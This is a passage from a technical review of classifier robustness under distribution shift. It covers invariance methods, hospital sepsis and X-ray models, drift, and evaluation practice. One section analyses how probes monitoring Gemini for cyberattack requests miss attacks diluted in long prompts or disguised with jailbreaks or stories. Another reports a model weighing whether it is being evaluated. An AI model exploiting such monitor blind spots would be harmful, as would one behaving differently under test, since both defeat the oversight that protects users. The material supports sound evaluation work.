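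Methods that look for invariant predictors automatically did not help either. On the eight tasks with enough source domains to use them, invariant risk minimization and four related methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data usually found none. The one odd result came from predicting whether students answer questions correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved target accuracy, even though that skill is clearly a cause of the outcome.

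Wang and colleagues similarly found that *distributionally robust optimization*, which trains a model for the worst distribution within some distance of the source, did no better than ordinary methods across their tests. The type of model and the tuning mattered more than the size or shape of the set of distributions considered.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) proves when knowledge of invariance can help a linear predictor with a few target labels. The main example has a label with two causes and two effects, such as a disease with two risk factors and two symptoms. The causes and one symptom shift by an amount t between source and target, while the way the disease produces the other symptom stays the same. The table gives the squared error on the target after training on unlimited source data.

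| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.33 |

Using all the features is best until t reaches about 1.22. For larger shifts, dropping the unstable symptom is better. Using only the causes is never best. Restricting a predictor to invariant features therefore makes it worse unless the shift is large enough.

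The developer also has to find out which symptom is unstable. If the source domains differ only in one of the causes, both symptoms look equally reliable in the source data. Invariant risk minimization then gives the same predictor as ordinary training on all the features, and that predictor's error grows without limit as t increases.

Labels from the target can show which candidate predictor is better there. Kostin and colleagues prove that choosing between two candidates whose target errors differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ labelled target examples, and that no algorithm can reliably choose with far fewer. At t = 1.5, the target error of the predictor with all the features is 0.08 higher than that of the predictor without the unstable symptom. At t = 3 the difference is 0.83, so the larger shift needs only about a tenth as many labels. Their guarantee for the method also requires a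 minimum number of target examples, which grows with the number of features. In simulations with medium-sized shifts, four target labels were too few to rule out the bad candidates, while eight gave much lower errors.

This analysis fits the benchmark results. Ordinary training does better than invariant methods when the shifts are moderate, when the stable features can't be identified from the source domains, or when those features predict too little. Kostin and colleagues give the last two as reasons why invariant methods often do worse on realistic benchmarks.

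### How the choice of shifts affects the results

None of the benchmarks is a random sample of the shifts that deployed systems encounter. WhyShift's 87.2% figure covers only pairs of domains where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, so it shows that concept shift is a common cause of large drops in these datasets, not that most shifts are concept shifts. On their own, the five comparisons of demographic groups, where the relative regret was small, could suggest that concept shift is rare. The 7,650 census pairs are less selective, but they cover only three questions about US residents.

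The choice of shifts also affects which methods look useful. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) argues that a benchmark is a good test of causal methods only if features that predict the label in the source become much less informative in the target or reverse their relationship with the label. Such benchmarks do not show a strong positive correlation between source and target accuracy. On benchmarks that do, a method that removes unstable features has little to gain, so a poor result is weak evidence of how the method would do under a reversal. Nastl and Hardt accept that other datasets might favour causal methods, and name two hospital prediction tasks as candidates, but they argue that supporters of these methods should provide the evidence.

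Target labels can affect results even when they are used only to choose a model's settings. In WhyShift's test from California to Puerto Rico, choosing settings by accuracy on labelled target data substantially improved both robust and tree-based methods. Three selection rules that used only source data gave similar results to one another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its runs.

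The main results from these benchmarks also leave out the pooled classifier. A relative regret of 40% could therefore mean that no single classifier suits both states, or that a good one exists but training on the source state didn't find it. The benchmarks contain labels for both domains, so researchers could find out which is true by training a pooled classifier on each pair, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did with frozen features on DomainBed's images.

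## Records of classifiers in use

Detailed public records of classifiers in use are scarce. The best come from Google DeepMind's work on monitoring Gemini and from hospitals, where later events show whether a prediction was right.

### Short attacks and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured nine error rates for their cyberattack probes. Five are for kinds of prompt that appear in the training data: ordinary short prompts, harmless short questions about security, short attacks, harmless conversations of several turns, and harmful conversations of several turns. The other four are for kinds left out of training: ordinary long prompts, long attacks, attacks modified with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and attacks rewritten as stories.

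The simplest probe, which averages the score w·x over all tokens, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, probably because averaging dilutes a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags prompts with an average above 0. A 100-token request with 100 tokens of ordinary text around it averages +1.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of −0.9994, compared with −1 for a harmless prompt. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the average scores of harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.0006.

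An *attention probe* learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but this may not be enough either. If each harmful token had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens would still have a tenth of the total weight, and the weighted average would be −0.5.

The table compares the main remedies. Only the methods in the first two rows are linear in the activations, because the attention probes first pass the activations through a small neural network.

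| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, peak of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

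The linear probe in the second row is trained the same way as the first, but in use it computes a running average in which each token counts half as much as the next, then takes the highest value of that average. In the example, this peak is close to +4 at any prompt length. A direction learned from short prompts can therefore still detect attacks in long ones, but averaging over the whole prompt hides them.

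Taking a peak makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because they contain more stretches of text that could exceed the threshold. Suppose any 10-token stretch of harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then causes a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens about 9%. The linear probe with the running average also flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations, so neither linear probe did well on all the test sets.

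Training the attention probe on long prompts cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources. So one classifier can work on both short and long prompts, though ordinary training on short prompts did not produce one. It is still unknown whether a linear classifier can do this, because Kramár and colleagues report no linear probe trained on long prompts. Their results may also understate how well linear probes can perform. They had tuned their training setup for larger probes, and on a set of public tasks their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression.

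Including a kind of prompt in training did not guarantee good results on it. The averaged linear probe missed 63% of harmful conversations, and the probe with 10-token windows missed 26%. This may be because only 41 of the roughly 3,200 training examples were conversations of this kind.

False alarms matter a lot here because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a probe that catches 91% of attacks and flags 0.7% of harmless prompts produces about 77 false alarms for every attack it catches. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a *cascade*, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies those with scores between two thresholds. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 8% of cases (about 3% according to an appendix). This cascade's weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

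The team chose its thresholds on validation data that contained no long prompts, so it could not have found the failure there. It could have seen from unlabelled traffic that some prompts were much longer than the training examples, but it needed labelled long attacks to measure the failure.

The published tests use substitutes for production traffic. Some of the ordinary short prompts are real, with personal details removed, and come from a different Google product than the training prompts. Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks. The team made long attacks by having Gemini reproduce related code repositories from memory, then inserting a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last repository. Google has since deployed such probes, but Kramár and colleagues give no error rates from that deployment.

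### A sepsis model across hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a linear classifier, a penalised logistic regression, to predict sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains part of the gap between this result and Epic's claims. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated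 the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted.

The two tests therefore differed in their labels as well as in their patients. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by repeating their judgement without giving useful warning.

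Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of labelling by applying three common definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 patient encounters. The performance of a single, locally trained model varied substantially with the definition.

Differences between patients seem to matter too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for Epic's first model from 11 sites. The average AUROC was 0.65, but it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and almost none of this variation was due to chance. The two hospitals with the lowest figures had the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, while the two with the highest figures had rates of 4% to 5%. AUROC does not depend directly on how common sepsis is, so a likely explanation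 is that the first two hospitals treat more complex patients. All four figures come from one study, so differing definitions are a less likely cause.

The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, uses decision trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems.

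| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The last column shows the effect of recording practice. In the first hour of care, the model's scores are unreliable without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run one. Two equally ill patients can have different inputs because one laboratory is faster. The exclusions also make the AUROCs higher than they would be if every sepsis case counted.

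The thresholds vary widely even though each site adjusted the model to its own data. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it adopted Emory's threshold of 37.

On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, so the second was clearly better. Epic changed the type of model, revised its methods and added local adjustment at the same time, so this comparison cannot show why the second version did better. It also does not show how well a single model would do at all four sites, because each site used its own version.

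Results also depend on what counts as one prediction. At Michigan, the second version's AUROC was 0.82 when each hospital stay counted once but 0.72 when every 15-minute score counted separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for tests of the first version. Differences in what was counted may explain part of that range.

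Clinical variables can be more informative in one department of a hospital than in another. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), 95% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 38% in intensive care. Some of this difference may reflect the number of patients, because a weak association is easier to detect in a large group. But scores with fixed rules did worse in departments where their inputs were less informative, while the performance of more flexible models varied less between departments.

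The Epic records are mainly evidence about whether source training finds a good classifier. The first version, trained at a few hospitals, did not work well at most of the others tested. Hospitals learned this only by labelling their own cases.

### Chest X-rays and the hospital behind them

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest medical evidence about whether a shared classifier exists. The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, and from both together. They tested the networks retrospectively on hospital records, not in clinical use, but the study includes all three classifiers needed to separate the two kinds of excess error. The table gives AUROCs.

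| Tested at | Trained at the other hospital | Pooled | Trained at the same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.805 | 0.802 |
| NIH | 0.717 | 0.733 | 0.750 |

With 1 − AUROC as a proxy for error, sharing a network did not raise error at Mount Sinai and raised it by 0.017 at NIH. Missing target labels raised error by 0.110 at Mount Sinai and 0.016 at NIH. The NIH differences are small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. A good shared network therefore existed for these two hospitals, but training on NIH images alone did not produce it. Training adjusted the whole network, so this does not show that one linear classifier on fixed features would have worked.

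The hospitals differed in all three of the ways seen in the sepsis studies:

- *Patients.* The average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH, and most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department.
- *Recording.* Technicians placed metal markers in the images in ways specific to each site, and image processing probably differed as well.
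- *Labelling.* The software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A network could recognise which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. On a test set that mixed both hospitals, a network trained on their pooled images had an AUROC of 0.931, far higher than on images from either hospital alone. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, so much of the network's performance on the mixed set came from recognising the hospital.

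Pooling may well have helped on images from a third source, in Indiana. The pooled network scored 0.815 there, while networks trained at a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756. Its 0.815 is also slightly higher than its results within Mount Sinai and NIH. Zech and colleagues compare the 0.815 with the 0.931 and conclude that the network's performance fell. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the estimates are rough.

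A second experiment gives better evidence that networks can rely in harmful ways on which hospital a patient came from. Zech and colleagues selected 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH so that 5% of each group had pneumonia. The resulting network had an AUROC of 0.739 on the mixed test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When they instead selected patients so that 9.9% of the Mount Sinai group and 0.1% of the NIH group had pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the mixed set but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

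The same problem can arise within a hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified which of the two every test image came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could learn to treat the wards' type of scanner as a sign of disease. That network would make new errors if the wards and the emergency department swapped scanners.

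Later work on COVID-19 found similar failures. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that the networks had high accuracy on X-rays from familiar sources and poor accuracy on others because they could use differences in machines and patient positioning. Performance can also drop within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network on two datasets from one institution. The datasets overlapped in time, but the second ran almost a year longer. The AUROC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second.

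### Drift over time

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a logistic regression to estimate the risk that a patient will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the model's original weights, learned from 2016 data, to more than 5 million veterans a year. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Most of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic, with no significant drift before it.

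The weights still seem to have ranked veterans about as well as before. In the first year, 3.76% of all veterans were hospitalised or died, and the top tenth contained 48.4% of them. In the last year, the rate was 2.97%. If the top tenth had again contained 48.4% of the cases, 14.4% of the veterans in it would have been hospitalised or died (0.484 × 2.97% ÷ 10%). The actual percentage was almost the same, so the rarer outcome explains nearly the whole decline from the first year. Kolla and colleagues also found that the AUROC was stable, although the predicted probabilities became less accurate for the veterans at highest risk.

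The pandemic changed the data as well as the patients. Phone and video appointments replaced office visits, which altered the inputs even for people whose health was the same. Some people who would have gone to hospital in 2019 may have stayed at home in 2020, which would have altered their labels. Kolla and colleagues did not measure how the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, so their study cannot separate these causes.

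*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) uses intensive-care data from Silesia, Poland, and distinguishes *level drift*, where only the overall risk changes, from *structural drift*, where the weights need to change. Between 2010 and 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death changed significantly. These changes partly cancelled out, so a fitted model still ranked patients well in later years. Its main error was predicting too many deaths. Correcting the constant term would fix most of that error, as it does under label shift.

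In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), three models that predict outcomes after surgery lost accuracy between 2014 and 2023. Repeated recalibration brought their predicted probabilities in line with the observed rates of death, pneumonia and readmission to hospital, but restored accuracy only for readmission.

Some models also transfer well to live use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports only a modest fall in AUROC for a model that predicts death after surgery. A change in the mix of patients may explain part of that fall, because the original data included outpatients and the later test covered only inpatients.

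### When predictions change outcomes

Using a classifier can cause concept shift, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would become seriously ill without early treatment. If treatment protects half of them, the records show only 100 cases, and the share of correct alerts appears to be 10% instead of 20%. A new model trained on these records would underestimate the risk for such patients. If staff then stopped treating them early, the rate of serious illness would return to 20%.

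Feedback can also make a classifier look better than it is. The sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used counts only patients for whom staff ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags only one of two patients with the same symptoms, the alert may prompt staff to order the culture and antibiotics for that patient. The flagged patient can then meet the definition, and the alert counts as correct, while the other patient counts as healthy.

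Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates did not change when the second version arrived and all four sites had already used alerts from the first. But a constant rate does not rule out a large effect, because labels could have shifted from patients the old version would have flagged to patients the new version did flag. That shift would also favour the new version in the comparison between the two, because only its scores triggered alerts during the study.

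*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) suggests randomly assigning hospitals, units or teams to use a model or not. This measures how the model affects patients. If software also scored patients in the groups not using the model, without showing staff the scores, those patients' outcomes would provide labels that the predictions had not influenced.

### Gaps in the records

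Missing labels hide some errors. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treats counts as healthy under the definition above, so if the model also missed the sepsis, its prediction is recorded as correct. The problem is worse for a monitor on an AI system, because nobody may ever discover that it missed a request for help with an attack.

Few deployments lead to a published test. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Patel and colleagues found only three studies of the first version that met their criteria, all by researchers at two universities. Hospitals that can run and publish such studies are probably not typical, and disappointing or surprising results may be more likely to be published. The published cases therefore cannot show how often classifiers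 fail in use.

Almost none of these records include a pooled classifier. Wong and colleagues could not have trained one because the four health systems analysed their data separately and shared no patient records. Zech and colleagues had images and labels from both hospitals, so they could train one.

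## What evaluators should test

An evaluator can learn much of what the deployment records don't show by labelling a few hundred examples from each place where the classifier will run. Before labelling any, the evaluator decides which data to keep out of training.

### Hold out whole domains

The evaluator first lists the domains the classifier will be used on, such as hospitals, years, product categories or prompt lengths, and then holds out whole domains from training. If the evaluator held out a random tenth of all examples instead, every domain would appear in both the training and test data, and the test would measure source accuracy again. A random split would have hidden a drop of about 0.25 in average AUROC for the lie-detecting probes of Al Zami and colleagues.

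A held-out domain has to differ from the training data in the ways that deployment will. A new subject is not enough if the prompt template stays the same, as it did in Nyoma's experiment. Records with a common origin, such as several X-rays of one patient, belong on the same side of the train-test split.

Evaluators must not use the held-out domains to choose the layer, penalty or threshold either. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on validation data that contained only two of their nine kinds of prompt, both of which also appeared in the training data.

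More examples per domain cannot make up for having few domains. Suppose a classifier is right 90%, 88%, 91%, 72% and 89% of the time at five held-out hospitals. The average is 86%, but as an estimate of average accuracy at new hospitals, it has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, no matter how many patients each hospital contributes. The 72% is a better indication than the average of how poorly the classifier could do at a sixth hospital.

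A test set is itself a domain, and language models may treat it as one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. A probe that works on activations from such runs may work less well on activations from ordinary use.

### Train three classifiers on the same features

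Next, evaluators should label a random sample from each target domain and split it into training and test sets. They should then train the source-only, pooled and target-trained classifiers on the same features, and test all three on the same target test examples.

The comparison depends on how much weight each domain gets in the pooled training loss. If the source has 100,000 examples and the target 600, the target supplies only 0.6% of that loss, and the pooled classifier will be almost identical to the source-only one. Giving each target example about 167 times the weight of a source example makes the two domains count equally. But with enough weight on the target, the pooled classifier becomes the target-trained one, and sharing a classifier appears to lose no accuracy. The evaluator therefore has to report the pooled classifier's source error as well.

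The target-trained classifier is a fair reference only if it has enough labels. Evaluators can check this by training it on 150, 300 and 600 examples. If its error falls from 18% to 13% to 10%, it would probably fall further with more labels, which would make the excess error from sharing one classifier larger than measured.

### Choose the repair that fits the pattern

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop has trained a linear classifier on 100,000 book reviews and that it has an 8% error rate on books. The shop labels 1,000 reviews in each of four other categories, using 600 from each for training and 400 for testing. For each of these categories, it trains a pooled classifier on reviews from books and that category.

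| Target category | Source-only | Pooled | Target-trained | Pooled classifier's error on books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Kitchen appliances | 24% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Video games | 22% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Clothing | 27% | 26% | 25% | 9% |

The classifier needs no fix for film reviews. For kitchen appliances, missing target labels add 13 points of error and sharing a classifier adds only 1, so a good shared classifier exists, but training on book reviews did not find it. The fix is more varied training data. If the shop expects to add categories, a few hundred labels from each of many categories will probably help more than thousands from one. Once kitchen reviews are in the training set, they no longer show how well the classifier works on a new category, so the shop should test the fix on a category it has not used, such as garden tools.

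Video games show the opposite pattern. Sharing adds 10 points, and the pooled classifier is also much worse on books. Perhaps "difficult" is a complaint about a novel but praise for a game. The shop can train a separate classifier for games, or use common weights plus a correction for each category, as in Daumé's method. Either option requires knowing each review's category. Before splitting the classifier, the shop should look for a feature that removes the conflict, as English proficiency largely did for incomes in Puerto Rico. Word pairs such as "difficult plot" and "difficult boss" might be enough.

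For clothing, all three classifiers are wrong about a quarter of the time, so neither more book reviews nor a separate classifier will help much. The shop can ask a second person to relabel 100 of the clothing reviews. If the two annotators agree on 97, the text has enough information to label the reviews but the features don't preserve it, so the shop needs a better representation, such as features from a newer pretrained network. If they disagree on 25, the shop should fix its labelling instructions first.

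These differences have sampling error, but less than they would with separate test sets, because all three classifiers are tested on the same 400 reviews. Suppose the pooled classifier corrects 60 of the source-only classifier's mistakes on kitchen reviews and makes 8 new ones. The improvement is then 13 points, give or take about 4, which is clearly more than sampling error. If the target-trained classifier corrects 14 of the pooled classifier's mistakes and makes 10 new ones, the excess error from sharing is 1 point, give or take about 2.4, so the true excess could be zero.

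### Measure errors at the threshold in use

A high AUROC does not guarantee good results at a fixed threshold. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for harmless prompts and around 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of harmless prompts and 64% of harmful ones. On a target where every score is 1 lower, the AUROC is still 0.92, but the same threshold flags only 26% of harmful prompts. If every score were 1 higher, it would flag 26% of harmless prompts. A new threshold would fix either problem once the evaluator noticed it.

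For each domain, the evaluator should report the rates of missed cases and false alarms at the threshold the system will use, both overall and for subgroups, because a classifier can fail on one group and still have good overall rates. A group that makes up 10% of a 400-example sample has only 40 labels, so a measured accuracy of 90% for that group is uncertain by about 9 percentage points. The evaluator can instead label 400 examples from each important group, then weight each group's results by its real share of the domain to get the overall figure.

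Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With a separate 5% significance test for each of ten groups, the chance that at least one looks bad by luck is about 40% if the tests are independent. Using a 0.5% significance level for each group lowers that chance to about 5%.

### How many labels the test needs

If a classifier has accuracy p on n random, independent examples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√[p(1 − p)/n]. At 90% accuracy, the margin is plus or minus 2.9 points with 400 labeled examples. Halving that margin takes 1,600 labeled examples.

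The formula does not work when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An evaluator who sees no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For n cases without errors, the upper bound is about 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without errors.

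Both calculations assume independent examples. Suppose instead that 400 labelled messages come from 20 conversations of 20 messages each, and that errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. The sample then provides about as much information as 83 independent messages, and the margin grows from 3 points to more than 6.

Rare cases are much harder to measure. Suppose a monitor scans a million prompts and flags 10,000, of which 100 are attacks. The evaluator labels a random sample of 3,000 unflagged prompts and finds no attacks. This bounds the share of attacks in the unflagged traffic at 0.1%, which still allows up to 990 attacks among the 990,000 unflagged prompts. The monitor might therefore have caught every attack or missed about nine tenths of them.

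To test a monitor that detects attacks, evaluators have to collect or write attacks, as Google's security experts did for the Gemini probes. If the monitor catches all of 300 test attacks, evaluators can put an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate, but only for attacks of the kind they tested.

### Better pretrained models can reduce the labels needed for training

In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (February 2026) study theoretically how many labels are needed to adapt a classifier, rather than to test it. They split a pretrained model into a feature extractor and a head, which turns features into a prediction. They keep both fixed and train only an *adapter* inserted between them. In their motivating example, the features of photos and clip art differ by a rotation and a shift. An adapter that undoes both lets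 the two domains use the same head, much as whitening does in the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but the adapter learns the correction from target labels.

Earlier theory typically bounded the target error by a sum of two terms, one that shrinks with the amount of pretraining data and one that shrinks with the number n of target labels. More pretraining data lowered the first term but left the rate in the second unchanged. Fukuchi and colleagues prove that the rate itself can improve. Ignoring logarithms, the squared error in their theorem falls at least as fast as

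n^(−2αβ/(2αβ + 1)).

α measures how smoothly the head responds to its input, with 1 as the best value. β is larger when the adapter can come from a simpler class of functions. When α = 1, increasing β from 1 to 2 improves the rate from n^(−2/3) to n^(−4/5). If the constant factors were 1, reaching a squared error of 0.01 would take about 1,000 labels at the first rate and 316 at the second. For the error rates of yes-or-no classifiers, the guaranteed exponents are half as large, so the guaranteed error falls more slowly as labels are added.

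The theorem requires that some adapter make the pretrained model almost exactly right on the target, and that a model with more pretraining need a simpler adapter. Both conditions are demanding. The paper leaves open how to pretrain a model so that the second condition holds. Its experiments fit the theory but are small. On the clip-art domain of Office-Home, a network with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while one with 26 million needed a deeper adapter.

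Even if the theory describes real models well, it does not reduce the number of labels needed for testing. An accuracy estimate from 400 test labels has the same margin of error whether the classifier needed 300 or 30,000 training labels to reach that accuracy.

### What unlabelled data can show

Evaluators usually have many target inputs before they have any labels, and they can use these to detect a change in the inputs. A simple method is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then test it on 1,000 new inputs from each domain. An accuracy of 55% would be about 4.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so the inputs would almost certainly have changed.

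A test that detects a change in the inputs can't show whether the change matters. Zech and colleagues' networks could identify the hospital behind nearly every X-ray, yet a network trained on data from both hospitals did well at each. A detected change is therefore a reason to collect labels, but failing to detect one doesn't prove that the classifier is safe. A system can also decline to answer on single inputs unlike the source data. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives algorithms for this, though λ remains unknown there too.

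Estimating target accuracy requires an assumption about the labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be determined only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumed type of shift are together consistent with only one p(y|x) for the target. They also show that assuming covariate shift can give a different accuracy estimate from assuming label shift on the same data.

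The phrase from the first section that is four times as common in unfavourable reviews illustrates this. Suppose it appears in 40% of unfavourable and 10% of favourable source reviews, with equally many of each. A classifier that calls a review unfavourable only when it contains the phrase is wrong on 35% of source reviews. On the target, the phrase appears in 13% of reviews instead of 25%. Under label shift, only 10% of target reviews are then unfavourable, and the error is 15%. Under covariate shift, more reviews lack the phrase, the classifier is still wrong on 40% of those, and the error is 37%. More unlabelled reviews would not show which figure is correct.

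### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on target inputs, but this is wrong if the classifier is over- or underconfident. Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which uses labelled source data to correct for this. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of held-out source examples, ATC sets a confidence threshold so that 5% of those examples fall below it. It then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs that fall below the same threshold.

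A linear example shows when this works. A classifier adds a reliable feature, whose sign gives the true label, to a spurious feature that is always +1 or −1. In the source data, the reliable feature's size is spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the spurious feature points the wrong way in 20% of cases. The classifier is wrong in the quarter of those cases where the reliable feature's size is below 1, so its error is 5%. If confidence is the size of the total score, 5% of cases have confidence below 0.5.

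If the spurious feature points the wrong way in 60% of target cases, the error and the share of scores below 0.5 both rise to 15%, so ATC is exactly right. But if the reliable feature's size also shrinks to between 0 and 1, the classifier is wrong whenever the spurious feature is, and the error is 60%. Only half of these errors score below 0.5, so ATC estimates 30%. The rule linking inputs to labels is the same throughout this example, so ATC can fail even under covariate shift. ATC assumes that the number of low-confidence inputs will continue to match the number of errors.

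In practice, ATC often estimates accuracy on the target data well. Its average error was 2.7 percentage points on FMoW's satellite images and 1.6 on Amazon reviews. On Living-17, where the target can contain kinds of animal missing from the source, the average error was 4.2 points for familiar kinds and 11.4 for new ones. The estimates are therefore weakest when the target contains kinds of examples missing from the source, as new deployments often do.

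### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses many networks instead of one to estimate target accuracy without target labels. For each pair of networks, the evaluator measures how often the two give the same answer on source inputs and on target inputs, and plots one rate against the other on the probit scale. In the paper's experiments, when these points lay close to a line, the networks' source and target accuracies lay close to nearly the same line. The evaluator can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

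On FMoW, the line fitted to agreement had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a network with 60% source accuracy, this line predicts a target accuracy of 54.8%, while the line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 53.1%. A refined version of the method also uses each network's agreement with the others. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with those of the two confidence methods.

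| Dataset | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement | R² of the agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam | 4.5 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 0.226 |

The method's main advantage is that an evaluator can compute the last column without target labels. The low values for iWildCam and Camelyon17 are a sign that the estimates there are unreliable. The method also works with saved versions of a single network from different points in its training, which takes less compute than training many networks.

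For logistic regression and other linear models, the agreement line did not match the accuracy line. An evaluator of a linear probe should therefore check that the lines match on labeled domains before using agreement to estimate accuracy on an unlabeled one.

The method assumes that networks which agree less on the target are also less accurate there. If all the networks learned the same misleading feature from the same source, they can give the same wrong answers.

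### Bounding the error from disagreement

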